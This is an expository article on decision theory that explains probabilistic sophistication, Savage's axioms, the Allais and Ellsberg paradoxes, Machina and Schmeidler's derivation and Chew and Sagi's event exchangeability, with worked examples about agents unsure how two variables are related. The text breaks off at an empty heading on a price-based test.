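# Probabilistic sophistication, and why it fails for agents who are unsure how variables are related

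## What can choices reveal about beliefs, and what does it mean for variables to be related?

In decision theory, a person's choices under uncertainty are probabilistically sophisticated when they look as though the person gives every event one probability, works out the odds of each outcome that an option offers, and compares options by those odds alone. The economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler defined this property and derived it from axioms in 1992. Economists had long made the stronger assumption that people maximise expected utility. Probabilistic sophistication keeps the part of that assumption about beliefs and drops the part about attitudes to risk.

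The best-known choices that lack probabilistic sophistication involve Daniel Ellsberg's urns, which hold balls of different colours in unknown proportions. A less familiar case is a person who can judge two quantities separately but doesn't know how they are related. For example, an investor may have a firm view of the chance that each of two companies fails next year, but no idea whether the failures would tend to come together. To see why that investor's choices may not fit any single probability distribution, we need to know how choices reveal probabilities, and what remains unknown when someone knows the chances of each variable but nothing about their relation.

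### Reading beliefs from bets

The standard vocabulary comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* by the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice, and an event is a set of states. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person choosing, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

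In Savage's example, a person has taken one brown egg and one white egg from the icebox and has broken neither. A visitor asks the person to name one egg and offers a dollar if that egg turns out to be good. There are four states, because each egg may be good or bad, and two acts, naming the brown egg or naming the white one.

| Act | Both good | Only brown good | Only white good | Neither good |
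|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake the dollar on brown | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Stake the dollar on white | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 |

The visitor also swaps both eggs for two that are certain to be good, whatever the guess, so that the prospect of a spoiled breakfast doesn't affect the choice. If the person stakes the dollar on the brown egg, Savage takes this to mean that they think a good brown egg is more probable than a good white one. He preferred this method to asking them, because he thought that opinions revealed only in answers to questions have little to do with how people behave under uncertainty.

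The inference requires assuming that the size of the prize doesn't affect which bet a person prefers. If someone bets on a brown egg when the prize is a dollar but on a white one when it is a penny, their choices don't reveal which colour they think is more likely. The inference also requires assuming that the person can rank all acts, so that they prefer one of any two or are indifferent, and their preferences never form a cycle. Savage considered a weaker requirement that would leave some pairs of acts unranked. He granted that it might capture the feeling of indecision, but guessed that it would not prove fruitful.

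So far the bets yield only comparisons ("more probable than"). We can get numbers by adding a coin that the person regards as fair. Three tosses produce eight sequences, which the person considers equally likely. Suppose they would rather stake the dollar on the brown egg than on any five of the eight sequences, but would rather stake it on six of the sequences than on the egg. Then their probability for a good brown egg lies between 5/8 and 6/8, and more tosses will narrow this range. Savage generalises this by dividing the set of states into ever more parts of nearly equal probability, and proves that only one probability measure fits the comparisons. A probability measure is a rule that gives each event a number no smaller than zero and the whole set of states the number 1, and whose numbers add up over events that cannot occur together.

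Two earlier writers had reached the same idea through prices. According to *The subjective theory*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti said that he had a complete exposition by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. On this approach, a person who will either buy or sell, at 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has a probability of 0.6 for rain. De Finetti added a test of consistency. If the same person also prices a ticket on "no rain" at 50 cents, an opponent can sell them both tickets for $1.10 and pay back one dollar whether or not it rains. A person can avoid such a sure loss only if their prices obey the rules of probability. The method assumes that the person has a single price at which they would take either side of the bet.

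Once a person has probabilities, every act turns into a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Say the person with the eggs gives the four states in the table the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Staking on brown is then a lottery with a 0.7 chance of a dollar, and staking on white one with a 0.6 chance. In general, write an act f as [x₁ on E₁; …; xₘ on Eₘ], meaning that it yields outcome x₁ if event E₁ occurs, and so on, and write μ for the probability measure. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates ranks acts by the number

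V(f) = μ(E₁)U(x₁) + … + μ(Eₘ)U(xₘ),

where U, the utility function, measures how much the person values each outcome. This is subjective expected utility. The choices pin down μ completely, and pin down U except for its zero point and its unit.

### Allais's choices and attitudes to risk

The most important postulate is Savage's sure-thing principle, which he introduced with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying some property. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican candidate was going to win the next election, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win. So he should buy without knowing who will win. For acts, the principle says that if two acts have the same outcomes as each other whenever an event fails to occur, the preference between them depends only on what they yield when it does occur. Replacing the shared outcomes with other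 shared outcomes should not change the preference.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people break this rule. Savage presented them as a lottery in which one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
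| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because a certain fortune seems better than a gamble with a small risk of winning nothing. Many of the same people choose D over C because the chances of winning are nearly equal (10% and 11%) and D's prize is five times as large. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. Someone who obeys the sure-thing principle and chooses A must therefore choose C.

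The clash shows up in the formula too. Preferring A to B requires

0.11 U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0),

and preferring D to C requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. No utility function can satisfy both.

Experiments on these choices have mostly used prizes of one and five million dollars. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, reports that A with D was the most common pair of answers, and that a majority gave it in some studies. Later researchers found similar departures over a wide range of prizes and probabilities. Savage himself chose A and D at first, but after laying out the tickets he changed his second choice and considered that he had corrected an error. He also conceded that anyone who still holds both preferences after thorough deliberation has to give up the principle or modify it.

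People who choose A and D still seem to have probabilities, however. Nothing in their choices suggests they doubt that each of the hundred tickets is equally likely. Someone could make both choices by following a simple rule that depends only on the prizes and their probabilities. Suppose the utilities of $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 1 and 2. For each step up in utility, the rule squares the chance of getting at least that far, then adds the results. A scores 1. B offers a 0.99 chance of at least $500,000 and a 0.10 chance of the larger prize, so it scores 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. C scores 0.11², or 0.0121, while D scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The rule therefore picks A and D, which violates expected utility. The economists John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed more general rules of this type in the 1980s. Allais's choices are thus evidence about how people use probabilities, but they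 don't settle whether people have them.

Some attitudes to risk can be defined without expected utility. A person is risk averse if they prefer getting a lottery's average payoff for certain to playing the lottery. For example, they prefer $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100. A mean-preserving spread is a change that makes a lottery's payoffs more dispersed but keeps their average the same. For example, if a lottery offers an even chance of $40 or $60, we can replace the $60 payoff with an even chance of $50 or $70. The new lottery pays $40 with probability 1/2, and $50 and $70 with probability 1/4 each. Its average is still $50, but its payoffs are more spread out. A person is spread averse if they dislike every mean-preserving spread.

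An expected-utility maximiser has either kind of aversion exactly when their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the spread just described lowers expected utility from about 7.04 to about 7.02. The definition of spread aversion mentions only lotteries and their averages, so it can also be applied to agents who do not maximise expected utility, such as people who choose as Allais's subjects did.

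### One number for the relation between two variables

Both acts in the egg bet pay when both eggs are good, and neither pays when both are bad, so the choice between them depends only on the two middle columns of the table. The choice shows which egg the person trusts more, but not whether they expect the eggs to be good or bad together, as they might if both came from the same carton.

Suppose the person gives each egg an even chance of being good. A marginal distribution like this gives the probabilities of one variable's values, taken alone. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. Let r be the probability that both eggs are good. Since the brown egg is good with probability 1/2, the probability that it is good and the white egg is bad must be 1/2 − r. The probabilities of the other two combinations follow in the same way.

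| | White good | White bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown good | r | 1/2 − r | 1/2 |
| Brown bad | 1/2 − r | r | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The single number r determines every cell in the table. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2, since no cell can be negative, and the row and column totals are the same for every value. At r = 0, exactly one egg is good, but the person doesn't know which. At r = 1/4, the eggs are independent, so learning that the brown egg is good doesn't change the probability that the white one is. At r = 1/2, the eggs are always alike, so breaking one reveals the state of both.

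The difference matters to anyone whose payoff depends on both eggs. Suppose each good egg pays $50. The total is $0 with probability r, $50 with probability 1 − 2r, and $100 with probability r. The average is $50 for every r, but raising r moves probability from the middle to the two ends in equal parts, which is a mean-preserving spread. At r = 0 the total is $50 for certain, and at r = 1/2 it is equally likely to be $0 or $100. A person who dislikes spreads has good reason to care about r, even though r doesn't change either egg's chance of being good.

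The same reasoning works for any marginals. If one event has probability a and another has probability b, the four cells are r, a − r, b − r and 1 − a − b + r. All four must be at least zero, so

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(a, b).

For example, if a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, r can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and it is 0.56 if the events are independent. The width of the range equals the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. It shrinks to zero as either event becomes certain or impossible, and is widest when both have probability 1/2. The marginals therefore constrain the relation least in the case of the two eggs.

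Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and they also apply to variables with many values. If u is the chance that one variable is at or below some level, and v is the chance that another is at or below a level of its own, then the chance that both are lies between max{0, u + v − 1} and min{u, v}. *Note on Improved Fréchet Bounds and Model-Free Pricing of Multi-Asset Options* gives the bounds in this form. It also reports that Tankov derived narrower bounds in 2011 for cases in which the joint distribution is already known at certain points.

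With two yes-or-no variables, the correlation coefficient carries the same information as r (for the eggs it is 4r − 1, which runs from −1 to 1). In other cases it can mislead. For example, suppose one variable is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another is its square. Their correlation is zero, even though the first variable determines the second. If two variables have three values each, fixing the marginals still leaves four numbers free, and a single coefficient cannot capture them all. How variables are related therefore has to mean their whole joint distribution.

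A bet can reveal r, just as it revealed the chance of a good brown egg. We can see how the agent ranks a dollar if both eggs are good against a dollar on various sets of coin sequences. Savage's postulates cover this bet like any other, so an agent who obeys them must act on a single value of r, even if it has never had any evidence about how the two eggs are related.

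## What is probabilistic sophistication, and how did Machina and Schmeidler derive it?

Probabilistic sophistication covers people who make Allais's choices as well as those who maximise expected utility. *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events* (Epstein and Zhang, 2000) splits it into two stages. The agent first turns acts into lotteries, then ranks the lotteries by expected utility or in some other way.

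f ≽ g means that the agent finds act f at least as good as act g, f ≻ g means that they strictly prefer f, and f ~ g means that they are indifferent. If the outcomes of f = [x₁ on E₁; …; xₘ on Eₘ] are all different, the lottery of f under the measure μ gives each outcome xᵢ the probability μ(Eᵢ). The agent is probabilistically sophisticated if there is one measure μ and one ranking of lotteries such that f ≽ g exactly when the lottery of f ranks at least as high as the lottery of g. The agent is then indifferent between any two acts with the same lottery. For example, if the agent gives a probability of 0.2 both to "only the brown egg is good" and to "neither egg is good", they must be indifferent between getting a dollar if the first is true and getting a dollar if the second is true.

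The 1992 definition also requires the ranking of lotteries to respect first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or something better, and for at least one outcome it gives a higher chance. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) gives an example from an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete.

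| Lottery | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
| Second | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

The first lottery dominates the second. It offers a 95% chance of at least $14 (compared with 90% for the second), the same 90% chance of at least $90, and a 90% chance of $96 (compared with 85%). Yet most subjects chose the second. By the 1992 definition their choices are not probabilistically sophisticated, although they knew the odds and may only have misjudged a complicated pair of lotteries. Requiring dominance therefore adds a substantive condition to the idea of choosing by probabilities, and some later authors leave it out.

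### Two agents with the same beliefs

Suppose Clara and Hugo both believe, as in the earlier example, that a brown egg is good with probability 0.7 and a white egg is good with probability 0.6. They value Allais's three prizes at 0, 1 and 2, as before. Clara maximises expected utility, while Hugo follows the squaring rule from the discussion of Allais.

Clara and Hugo would both rather bet on the brown egg than on the white one, whatever the prize. But they disagree about whether to risk a sure prize for a larger one. Offered either $500,000 for certain or $2,500,000 if the brown egg is good, Clara scores the gamble at 1.4 and the sure prize at 1, so she gambles. Hugo scores the gamble at 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, so he takes the sure prize. In Allais's gambles, Clara chooses B and D, while Hugo chooses A and D.

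We can learn Hugo's beliefs from his choices between bets, but not by reading his prices as probabilities. Suppose that for small sums his utility is proportional to money. A ticket that pays a dollar if the brown egg is good is then worth 49 cents to him, and one that pays a dollar if it is bad is worth 9 cents. On de Finetti's reading, his probabilities would add up to 0.58, and he would seem not to have consistent beliefs. If we instead ask him to choose between betting on the brown egg and betting on various sets of coin sequences, we recover a probability of 0.7, the same as for Clara. Squaring doesn't change which of two chances is larger, so it can't affect his choice between two bets with the same prizes.

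Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, wanted to derive probabilities for people like Hugo as well as for people like Clara. They observed that the classical derivations were supposed to separate beliefs from attitudes to risk, but all relied on the sure-thing principle or a close relative of it, and so required the agent to maximize expected utility. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, credit Ramsey with the first set of assumptions about choice that imply probabilistic beliefs, but note that he simply imposed expected utility. They also find the idea of probabilistic sophistication in the work of the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that a person facing a one-off event estimates the odds and then feels towards it as towards any other probability.

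### The axioms

Savage's first six axioms are enough when every act has finitely many outcomes (his seventh covers the other acts). Machina and Schmeidler's 1992 theorem keeps four of those six, drops one and strengthens one.

| Savage's axiom | What it means | In the 1992 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| P1, ordering | The agent can rank any two acts, and the ranking has no cycles | Kept |
| P2, sure-thing principle | Outcomes that two acts share have no effect on the preference between them | Dropped |
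| P3, monotonicity | A better outcome on an event makes for a better act, unless the event is null | Kept |
| P4, comparative probability | Which of two events the agent prefers to bet on does not depend on the prizes | Strengthened to P4* |
| P5, non-triviality | The agent prefers some outcome to some other | Kept |
| P6, small-event continuity | Changing the outcome on a small enough event never reverses a strict preference | Kept |

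In P3, a null event is one on which no change of outcome ever matters to the agent, as if they thought it impossible. More exactly, P6 requires that if f ≻ g, then for any outcome x, however good or terrible, the agent can divide the states into finitely many events so that putting x on any one of them, in either f or g, doesn't change the preference. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, motivates this with coin tosses. If each state includes the results of infinitely many tosses, then any particular sequence of, say, fifty results is so unlikely that the agent will ignore what happens if it comes up. The coin needn't be fair, but there must be infinitely many states.

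P4* applies to two events A and B that cannot occur together. Take two prizes x ≻ x′, two more prizes z ≻ z′, and any two acts h and h′. If

[x on A; x′ on B; h elsewhere] ≽ [x′ on A; x on B; h elsewhere],

then

[z on A; z′ on B; h′ elsewhere] ≽ [z′ on A; z on B; h′ elsewhere].

In words, if the agent would rather have the better prize on A than on B, they must still want it on A when we change the two prizes or what they receive if neither A nor B occurs. The idea is that such a stable preference could only come from believing that A is at least as probable as B.

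In the egg bet, let A be "only the brown egg is good" and B be "only the white egg is good". Suppose a person bets the dollar on the brown egg. The visitor then swaps the payoffs of both bets in the other two states, so that each bet pays nothing if both eggs are good and a dollar if neither is. Under P4*, the person must still prefer the bet that also pays a dollar in A to the one that also pays a dollar in B.

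Allais's choices do not conflict with P4*. Gamble A pays the same prize on all of the first eleven tickets, so moving from gamble A to gamble B doesn't swap a pair of prizes between two events, and P4* doesn't apply. The sure-thing principle covers many more comparisons, including this one. Epstein and Zhang explain that an axiom about beliefs should cover only simple swaps because, if outcomes vary within either of the events being compared, the agent's preference reflects their attitude to uncertainty as well as which event they think more likely.

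Kopylov shows in three steps that an agent who satisfies both P2 and P4 also satisfies P4*. Suppose the agent prefers having x on A to having it on B, with h elsewhere. P2 lets us replace h with the worse prize x′, which leaves two plain bets. P4 lets us change the prizes to z and z′. P2 then lets us put h′ elsewhere. The converse fails when there are at least three outcomes. Hugo, for example, satisfies P4* but violates P2. So the 1992 axioms, taken together, are weaker than Savage's, even though P4* is stronger than P4.

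### The theorem and how its proof works

The theorem concerns acts with finitely many outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy P1, P3, P4*, P5 and P6 exactly when there is a probability measure μ and a function W on lotteries such that

f ≽ g if and only if W(lottery of f under μ) ≥ W(lottery of g under μ).

There is only one such μ, and it is convex-ranged, meaning that for any event and any fraction, some part of the event has that fraction of its probability. W is not constant. It gives a dominating lottery a higher value than the lottery it dominates, and it changes without jumps as we gradually shift probability from one lottery to another. Expected utility and Hugo's squaring rule are both possible forms of W.

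The proof builds the probabilities much as Savage did. A counts as at least as likely as B if the agent weakly prefers a bet on A to a bet on B with the same prizes. P4* ensures that the choice of prizes makes no difference, and P1 ensures that the comparisons cover all events without cycles. The comparisons must also be additive, meaning that if A is at least as likely as B, and neither can occur together with C, then "A or C" must be at least as likely as "B or C". This follows from P4* because adding C changes both bets in the same way, so that both pay the better prize on C, and what the bets pay where they pay the same prize doesn't affect which one the agent prefers. The same applies to any overlap between A and B. P6 then ensures that the states can be divided into parts as unlikely as we like. As with the coin sequences, finer and finer parts narrow the probability of each event down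 to a single number.

We still have to show that the agent's preferences between acts depend only on the acts' lotteries. If two events that cannot occur together are equally likely, the agent is indifferent to swapping their outcomes, because P4* applies in both directions. A series of swaps can turn any act into any other act with the same lottery. Suppose E₁, E₂ and E₃ are equally likely, and compare an act that pays $10, $20 and $30 on them with one that pays $20, $30 and $10. Swapping the outcomes on E₁ and E₂ turns the first act into $20, $10 and $30, and then swapping those on E₂ and E₃ gives the second act. The agent is indifferent at each step, so by P1 they are indifferent between the two acts. When the events have unequal probabilities, we cut them into equally likely pieces before swapping.

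Dominance follows from P3. If one lottery dominates another, we can arrange the outcomes of both from worst to best over the same states. The act that yields the dominating lottery is then at least as good in every state and better on some non-null event. Finally, P6 rules out jumps in the ranking of lotteries, so a function W can represent the ranking.

The proof uses P4* both for additivity and for the swaps, and P4 could not replace it. P4 concerns only bets that pay one prize on an event and a lesser prize everywhere else. In Savage's theory, the sure-thing principle lets us apply what we learn from these bets to other acts. Without that principle, an agent can satisfy P4 even if no single probability measure fits its beliefs. For example, an agent might be unable to decide between two probability measures for three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which will occur. One measure gives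 them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The agent calculates an act's expected payoff under each measure and judges the act by the lower one.

| A dollar on | Expected payoff under the two measures | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.30 and $0.30 | $0.30 |
| B | $0.20 and $0.50 | $0.20 |
| A or C | $0.80 and $0.50 | $0.50 |
| B or C | $0.70 and $0.70 | $0.70 |

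These bets keep the same order for any two prizes, so the agent satisfies P4. If we divide the three events finely enough, for example with a coin, the agent can also satisfy P1, P3, P5 and P6. But the agent would rather bet on A than on B, and on "B or C" than on "A or C", so a single probability measure would have to make A both more and less probable than B. P4* rules this pattern out, because under it the preference between betting on A and betting on B can't depend on what both bets pay on C. Many people show this pattern when they bet on Ellsberg's urns.

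### A shorter derivation with a roulette wheel

P6 requires infinitely many states, so the 1992 theorem cannot apply to the egg problem, which has only four. In *Bayes without Bernoulli*, Machina and Schmeidler (1995) avoided this requirement by giving the agent a randomising device with known odds, such as a roulette wheel. They borrowed this approach from Anscombe and Aumann, who had used it in 1963 to simplify the derivation of expected utility. In this setting, an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds rather than a fixed prize.

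Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, list the axioms and apply them to finite sets of states. Four of them are familiar: the agent can rank all acts consistently, the ranking has no jumps, a dominating lottery on a non-null event makes for a better act, and the agent is not indifferent between everything. The fifth, replacement, takes over the work of P4*. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst, and let A and B be two events that cannot occur together. Suppose that for some number α,

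[b on A; w elsewhere] ~ [b with chance α, otherwise w, on both A and B; w elsewhere].

Then for any lotteries p and q, and any act h,

[p on A; q on B; h elsewhere] ~ [p with chance α, otherwise q, on both A and B; h elsewhere].

The number α is the probability of A, given that A or B occurs. For Clara and Hugo, "only the brown egg is good" has probability 0.2 and "only the white egg is good" has probability 0.1, so α is 2/3. They would be equally happy to get the best prize if only the brown egg is good, or to get a 2/3 chance of that prize if either event occurs, because both offers win with probability 0.2. Under the replacement axiom, α is the same whatever the prizes are. If A and B together cover all the states, α is the probability of A. The method yields exact probabilities from a few choices, but it assumes that the agent accepts the odds of the wheel, whereas the 1992 derivation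 starts from purely subjective uncertainty.

The title of *Bayes Without Bernoulli* refers to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in the eighteenth century that people should weigh the utility of money by its probability. In the working paper, Machina and Schmeidler (1994) argue that the essence of "Bayesian rationality" is to assign probabilities to events, calculate with them correctly and update them properly. On this view, Hugo is as good a Bayesian as Clara.

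### Agents who use probabilities but fail the 1992 axioms

Choosing by probabilities does not require all of the 1992 axioms. Grant (1995), in *Subjective Probability Without Monotonicity*, questioned P3. His subtitle mentions "Machina's Mom", who has one indivisible treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either for certain. If p is the probability that the elder child gets the treat, we can represent her preferences by p(1 − p), which is 0 when either child gets it for certain and 0.25 when they have equal chances. She cares only about probabilities, but she violates P3. Since she is indifferent between the two outcomes, P3 implies that she should stay indifferent when we replace one with the other in half of the states, as the coin toss does.

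Grant derived probabilities from either of two weaker conditions. Suppose an agent prefers x to y on the whole of some event, with everything else fixed. Under the "upper" condition, having x on part of the event and y on the rest must also be better than having y on all of it. The mother satisfies this because she never finds a mixture of two options worse than the less attractive one. Under the "lower" condition, having x on the whole event must be better than having x on only part of it and y on the rest. This suits people who dislike mixtures. For example, a traveller who has to pack before learning the destination may like Oslo and Rome equally but prefer either one for certain to a coin toss between them.

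Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker simplified the other half of the derivation, the step from bets to acts with many outcomes. In *A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility* (1992), they introduced the axiom of cumulative dominance, which extends stochastic dominance to acts whose events may lack probabilities. Under this axiom, an agent must find an act f at least as good as an act g if, for every outcome, the agent would at least as soon bet that f will yield that outcome or a better one as bet that g will. Sarin and Wakker applied the axiom to probabilistic sophistication in a short paper in 2000. If the agent's comparisons between bets already fit a probability measure, cumulative dominance makes the long series of swaps unnecessary. When f and g have the same lottery, they are equally likely to yield any given outcome or a better one. The agent is then indifferent between the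 two bets for every outcome, and so must be indifferent between f and g.

*Event Exchangeability* (Chew and Sagi 2005, published in 2006) went further and dispensed with both monotonicity and continuity. It presents two agents who choose by probabilities but fail the 1992 axioms. One of them ranks lotteries of money by their average payoff and breaks ties in favor of the lower variance. This agent prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $40 or $60. But if we replace the $50 with $0 on any event with positive probability, however small, the average falls below $50 and the preference reverses. The agent therefore violates P6 but satisfies all of Savage's other axioms.

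The other agent receives amounts of two goods, say apples and pears. A bundle of a apples and c pears is worth (1 + a)(1 + c) to them. They value a lottery at the average worth of its bundles, minus a dispersion penalty equal to half the average distance between each bundle and the average bundle. They like more of both goods, and their preferences have no jumps. Five pears are worth 6 to them and four apples are worth 5, so they prefer the pears. Suppose they have four apples for certain, and we replace the apples with five pears if a fair coin lands heads. The average worth rises to 5.5, but the penalty is about 1.6, so the value of the act falls from 5 to about 3.9. Giving them a better outcome on heads has made the act worse, which violates P3.

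The same agent also violates P4. If the better prize is five pears and the lesser one is four apples, they would rather bet on an impossible event, and so get the apples for certain, than bet on heads. If the better prize is one apple and one pear and the lesser one is nothing, they would rather bet on heads, which they value at about 2.1, than on the impossible event, which they value at 1. The prizes affect which event they want to bet on, even though they are sure of both events' probabilities. Chew and Sagi consider such preferences arguably unobjectionable, and the example gives good reason to regard P3 and P4 as partly assumptions about tastes.

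### Starting from events that can trade places

To cover these agents, Chew and Sagi returned to an idea of Ramsey and de Finetti. Two events that cannot occur together are exchangeable if the agent is always indifferent to swapping their outcomes, whatever happens elsewhere. It is tempting to conclude that the agent thinks exchangeable events equally likely, but this needs further assumptions. Suppose that A, B₁, B₂ and C cover all the states, and that an agent who receives x, y₁, y₂ and z on them (each between 0 and 1) values the act at

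x + z + (y₁ + y₂)/2 + x(y₁ − y₂)/4.

When y₁ and y₂ are equal, the last term is zero, so A and C are each exchangeable with "B₁ or B₂". But they are not exchangeable with each other. If the agent receives 1 on B₁ and 0 on B₂, adding a payoff of 1 on A gives a total value of 1.75, while adding it on C gives 1.5.

Chew and Sagi exclude such cases with three axioms:

- Completeness: of any two events that cannot occur together, one contains a part that is exchangeable with the other.
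- Non-satiation: if E and E′ are exchangeable, and we enlarge E by adding a non-null event from outside both, then no part of E′ is exchangeable with the enlarged event.
- The Archimedean axiom: no infinite sequence of non-null events, no two of which can occur together, has each event exchangeable with the next.

They count one event as more likely than another if it contains an event exchangeable with the other and the remainder is non-null. The hardest part of the proof is showing that these comparisons never form a cycle. Suppose that E is at least as likely as E′, which is at least as likely as E″, and yet E″ is more likely than E. We can then cut the surplus piece off E″, leaving an exact match for E. Since E′ is at least as likely as E″, we can cut a matching piece off E′, then one off E, then another off E″, and so on forever. The pieces would form an infinite sequence of exchangeable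 events, which the Archimedean axiom rules out. Agents satisfy the three axioms exactly when they have a unique probability measure that makes exchangeable events equally likely, and they are indifferent between acts that give the same lottery under it. The measure must also either allow events to be divided endlessly or consist of finitely many equally likely pieces. The four states in the egg example are not equally likely, so they would again need a coin or some other device.

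This account does not cover Grant's mother if the only possible outcomes are that one child or the other gets the treat. She is then indifferent between a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance for the elder child, so an event with probability 0.4 is exchangeable with its complement, which violates non-satiation. The violation disappears if it is also possible for both children or neither to get chocolate, because she would rather give chocolate to both with probability 0.6 than with probability 0.4. Chew and Sagi prove that either of Grant's conditions implies non-satiation when there is always some outcome good enough to improve an act and another bad enough to worsen it.

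Completeness is by far the strongest of the three axioms. Chew and Sagi (2004), in an earlier version of *Event Exchangeability*, illustrate this with an urn of 100 balls. Fifty are red and numbered 1 to 50, and the other fifty are green or blue in unknown proportions. Suppose that green and blue are exchangeable, as are any two events that contain the same number of balls. By completeness, green must match some number n of the red balls. Blue then matches another n, so "green or blue" matches 2n red balls. But "green or blue" contains fifty balls and therefore matches all fifty red ones, so n must be 25. The agent therefore treats green as having a probability of 1/4, with no evidence about how many balls are green. Given P3, completeness even implies P4*. If an agent finds no set of red balls an acceptable substitute for green, they violate completeness and the theorem doesn't apply to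 them.

Epstein and Zhang, and also Kopylov, responded by applying the axioms only to some events. Their agents are probabilistically sophisticated when they bet on events to which they assign probabilities, and the theory leaves their other choices open. An agent may assign probabilities to two events but not to their overlap, as Epstein and Zhang illustrate with an example from Zhang's earlier work. An urn holds 100 balls in four colours, of which 50 are red or blue and 50 are green or blue. The agent knows that "red or blue" and "green or blue" each have a probability of 1/2, but doesn't know the probability of blue, which is where the two events overlap. Similarly, a person who gives the brown egg and the white egg each an even chance of being good, but has no idea how the eggs are related, assigns no probability to both being good.

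## Which choices show that no single probability lies behind them?

To show that an agent has no single probability measure, we need choices that conflict with every measure, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Bets with the same two possible prizes are enough. Probabilistically sophisticated agents who share a measure, like Clara and Hugo, all rank such bets the same way because of dominance. So if a person's choices among these bets fit no measure, their attitude to risk can't be the reason. Ellsberg published two examples of such choices in 1961.

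### Ellsberg's urns

The first urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the agent chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually choose bets I and IV, the two with known chances of winning. The chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I, but could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for bet II. It is 2/3 for bet IV, but could be anything from 1/3 to 1 for bet III.

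We can check these choices against P4*, taking red and black as the two events:

1. Bets I and II differ only in whether the $100 is on red or on black. Both pay nothing on yellow.
2. By choosing I, the agent shows that they want the $100 on red.
3. If we raise the payoff on yellow from nothing to $100 in both bets, I becomes III and II becomes IV.
4. P4* says that a change on yellow must not affect where the agent wants the other $100, so they must find III at least as good as IV. But they choose IV.

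The same conflict appears in the probabilities. Choosing I requires p(red) > p(black). Choosing IV requires p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), which means p(black) > p(red).

Ellsberg tried his examples on well-known economists and statisticians. Kopylov quotes Ellsberg's report that some kept to Savage's axioms, some violated them cheerfully, and others did so "sadly but persistently". Savage was in the last group, although he had corrected his answer to Allais's problem.

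The second example uses two urns, and Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) ran a version of it in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* with two bags of twenty chips each. Bag A holds ten orange and ten green chips, and bag B holds orange and green chips in unknown numbers. Drawing one chip from each bag gives four possible states, as with the two eggs.

| Bet | Both orange | A orange, B green | A green, B orange | Both green |
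|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange from A | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Orange from B | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Green from A | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Green from B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

People usually prefer to bet on bag A, whichever colour wins. An agent with this preference wants the $100 in the second column rather than the third when choosing between the first two bets, but in the third rather than the second when choosing between the last two. The pairs otherwise differ only in the outer columns, where both bets in a pair pay the same, so the agent again violates P4*. Orange from B and green from B would each need a probability below 1/2, which is impossible because one of them must happen.

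An agent who chooses to bet on orange from bag A rather than orange from bag B might suspect that bag B contains few orange chips, so this choice alone doesn't rule out a single probability measure. Echenique and colleagues removed this explanation by letting subjects pick their winning colour first. In one of their questions, bag B also paid a bonus. A subject with a probability for each colour in bag B would pick the more likely colour, or either one if they were equally likely. Bag B would then offer at least as good a chance of winning as bag A, and a larger prize. A subject who still chooses bag A therefore can't be using a single probability measure.

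Hugo's squaring rule explains Allais's choices but not Ellsberg's. Suppose he accepts that red has a probability of 1/3 and prefers bet I to bet II. He must then give black less than 1/3 and yellow more than 1/3, so "red or yellow" gets more than 2/3. Bet III scores more than 4/9 by his rule and bet IV scores exactly 4/9, so he chooses III. Agents with the same probabilities can disagree about Allais's gambles because those have three prizes. Ellsberg's bets have only two, so agents with the same probabilities who prefer a better chance of winning must rank them the same way.

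### A test that uses prices

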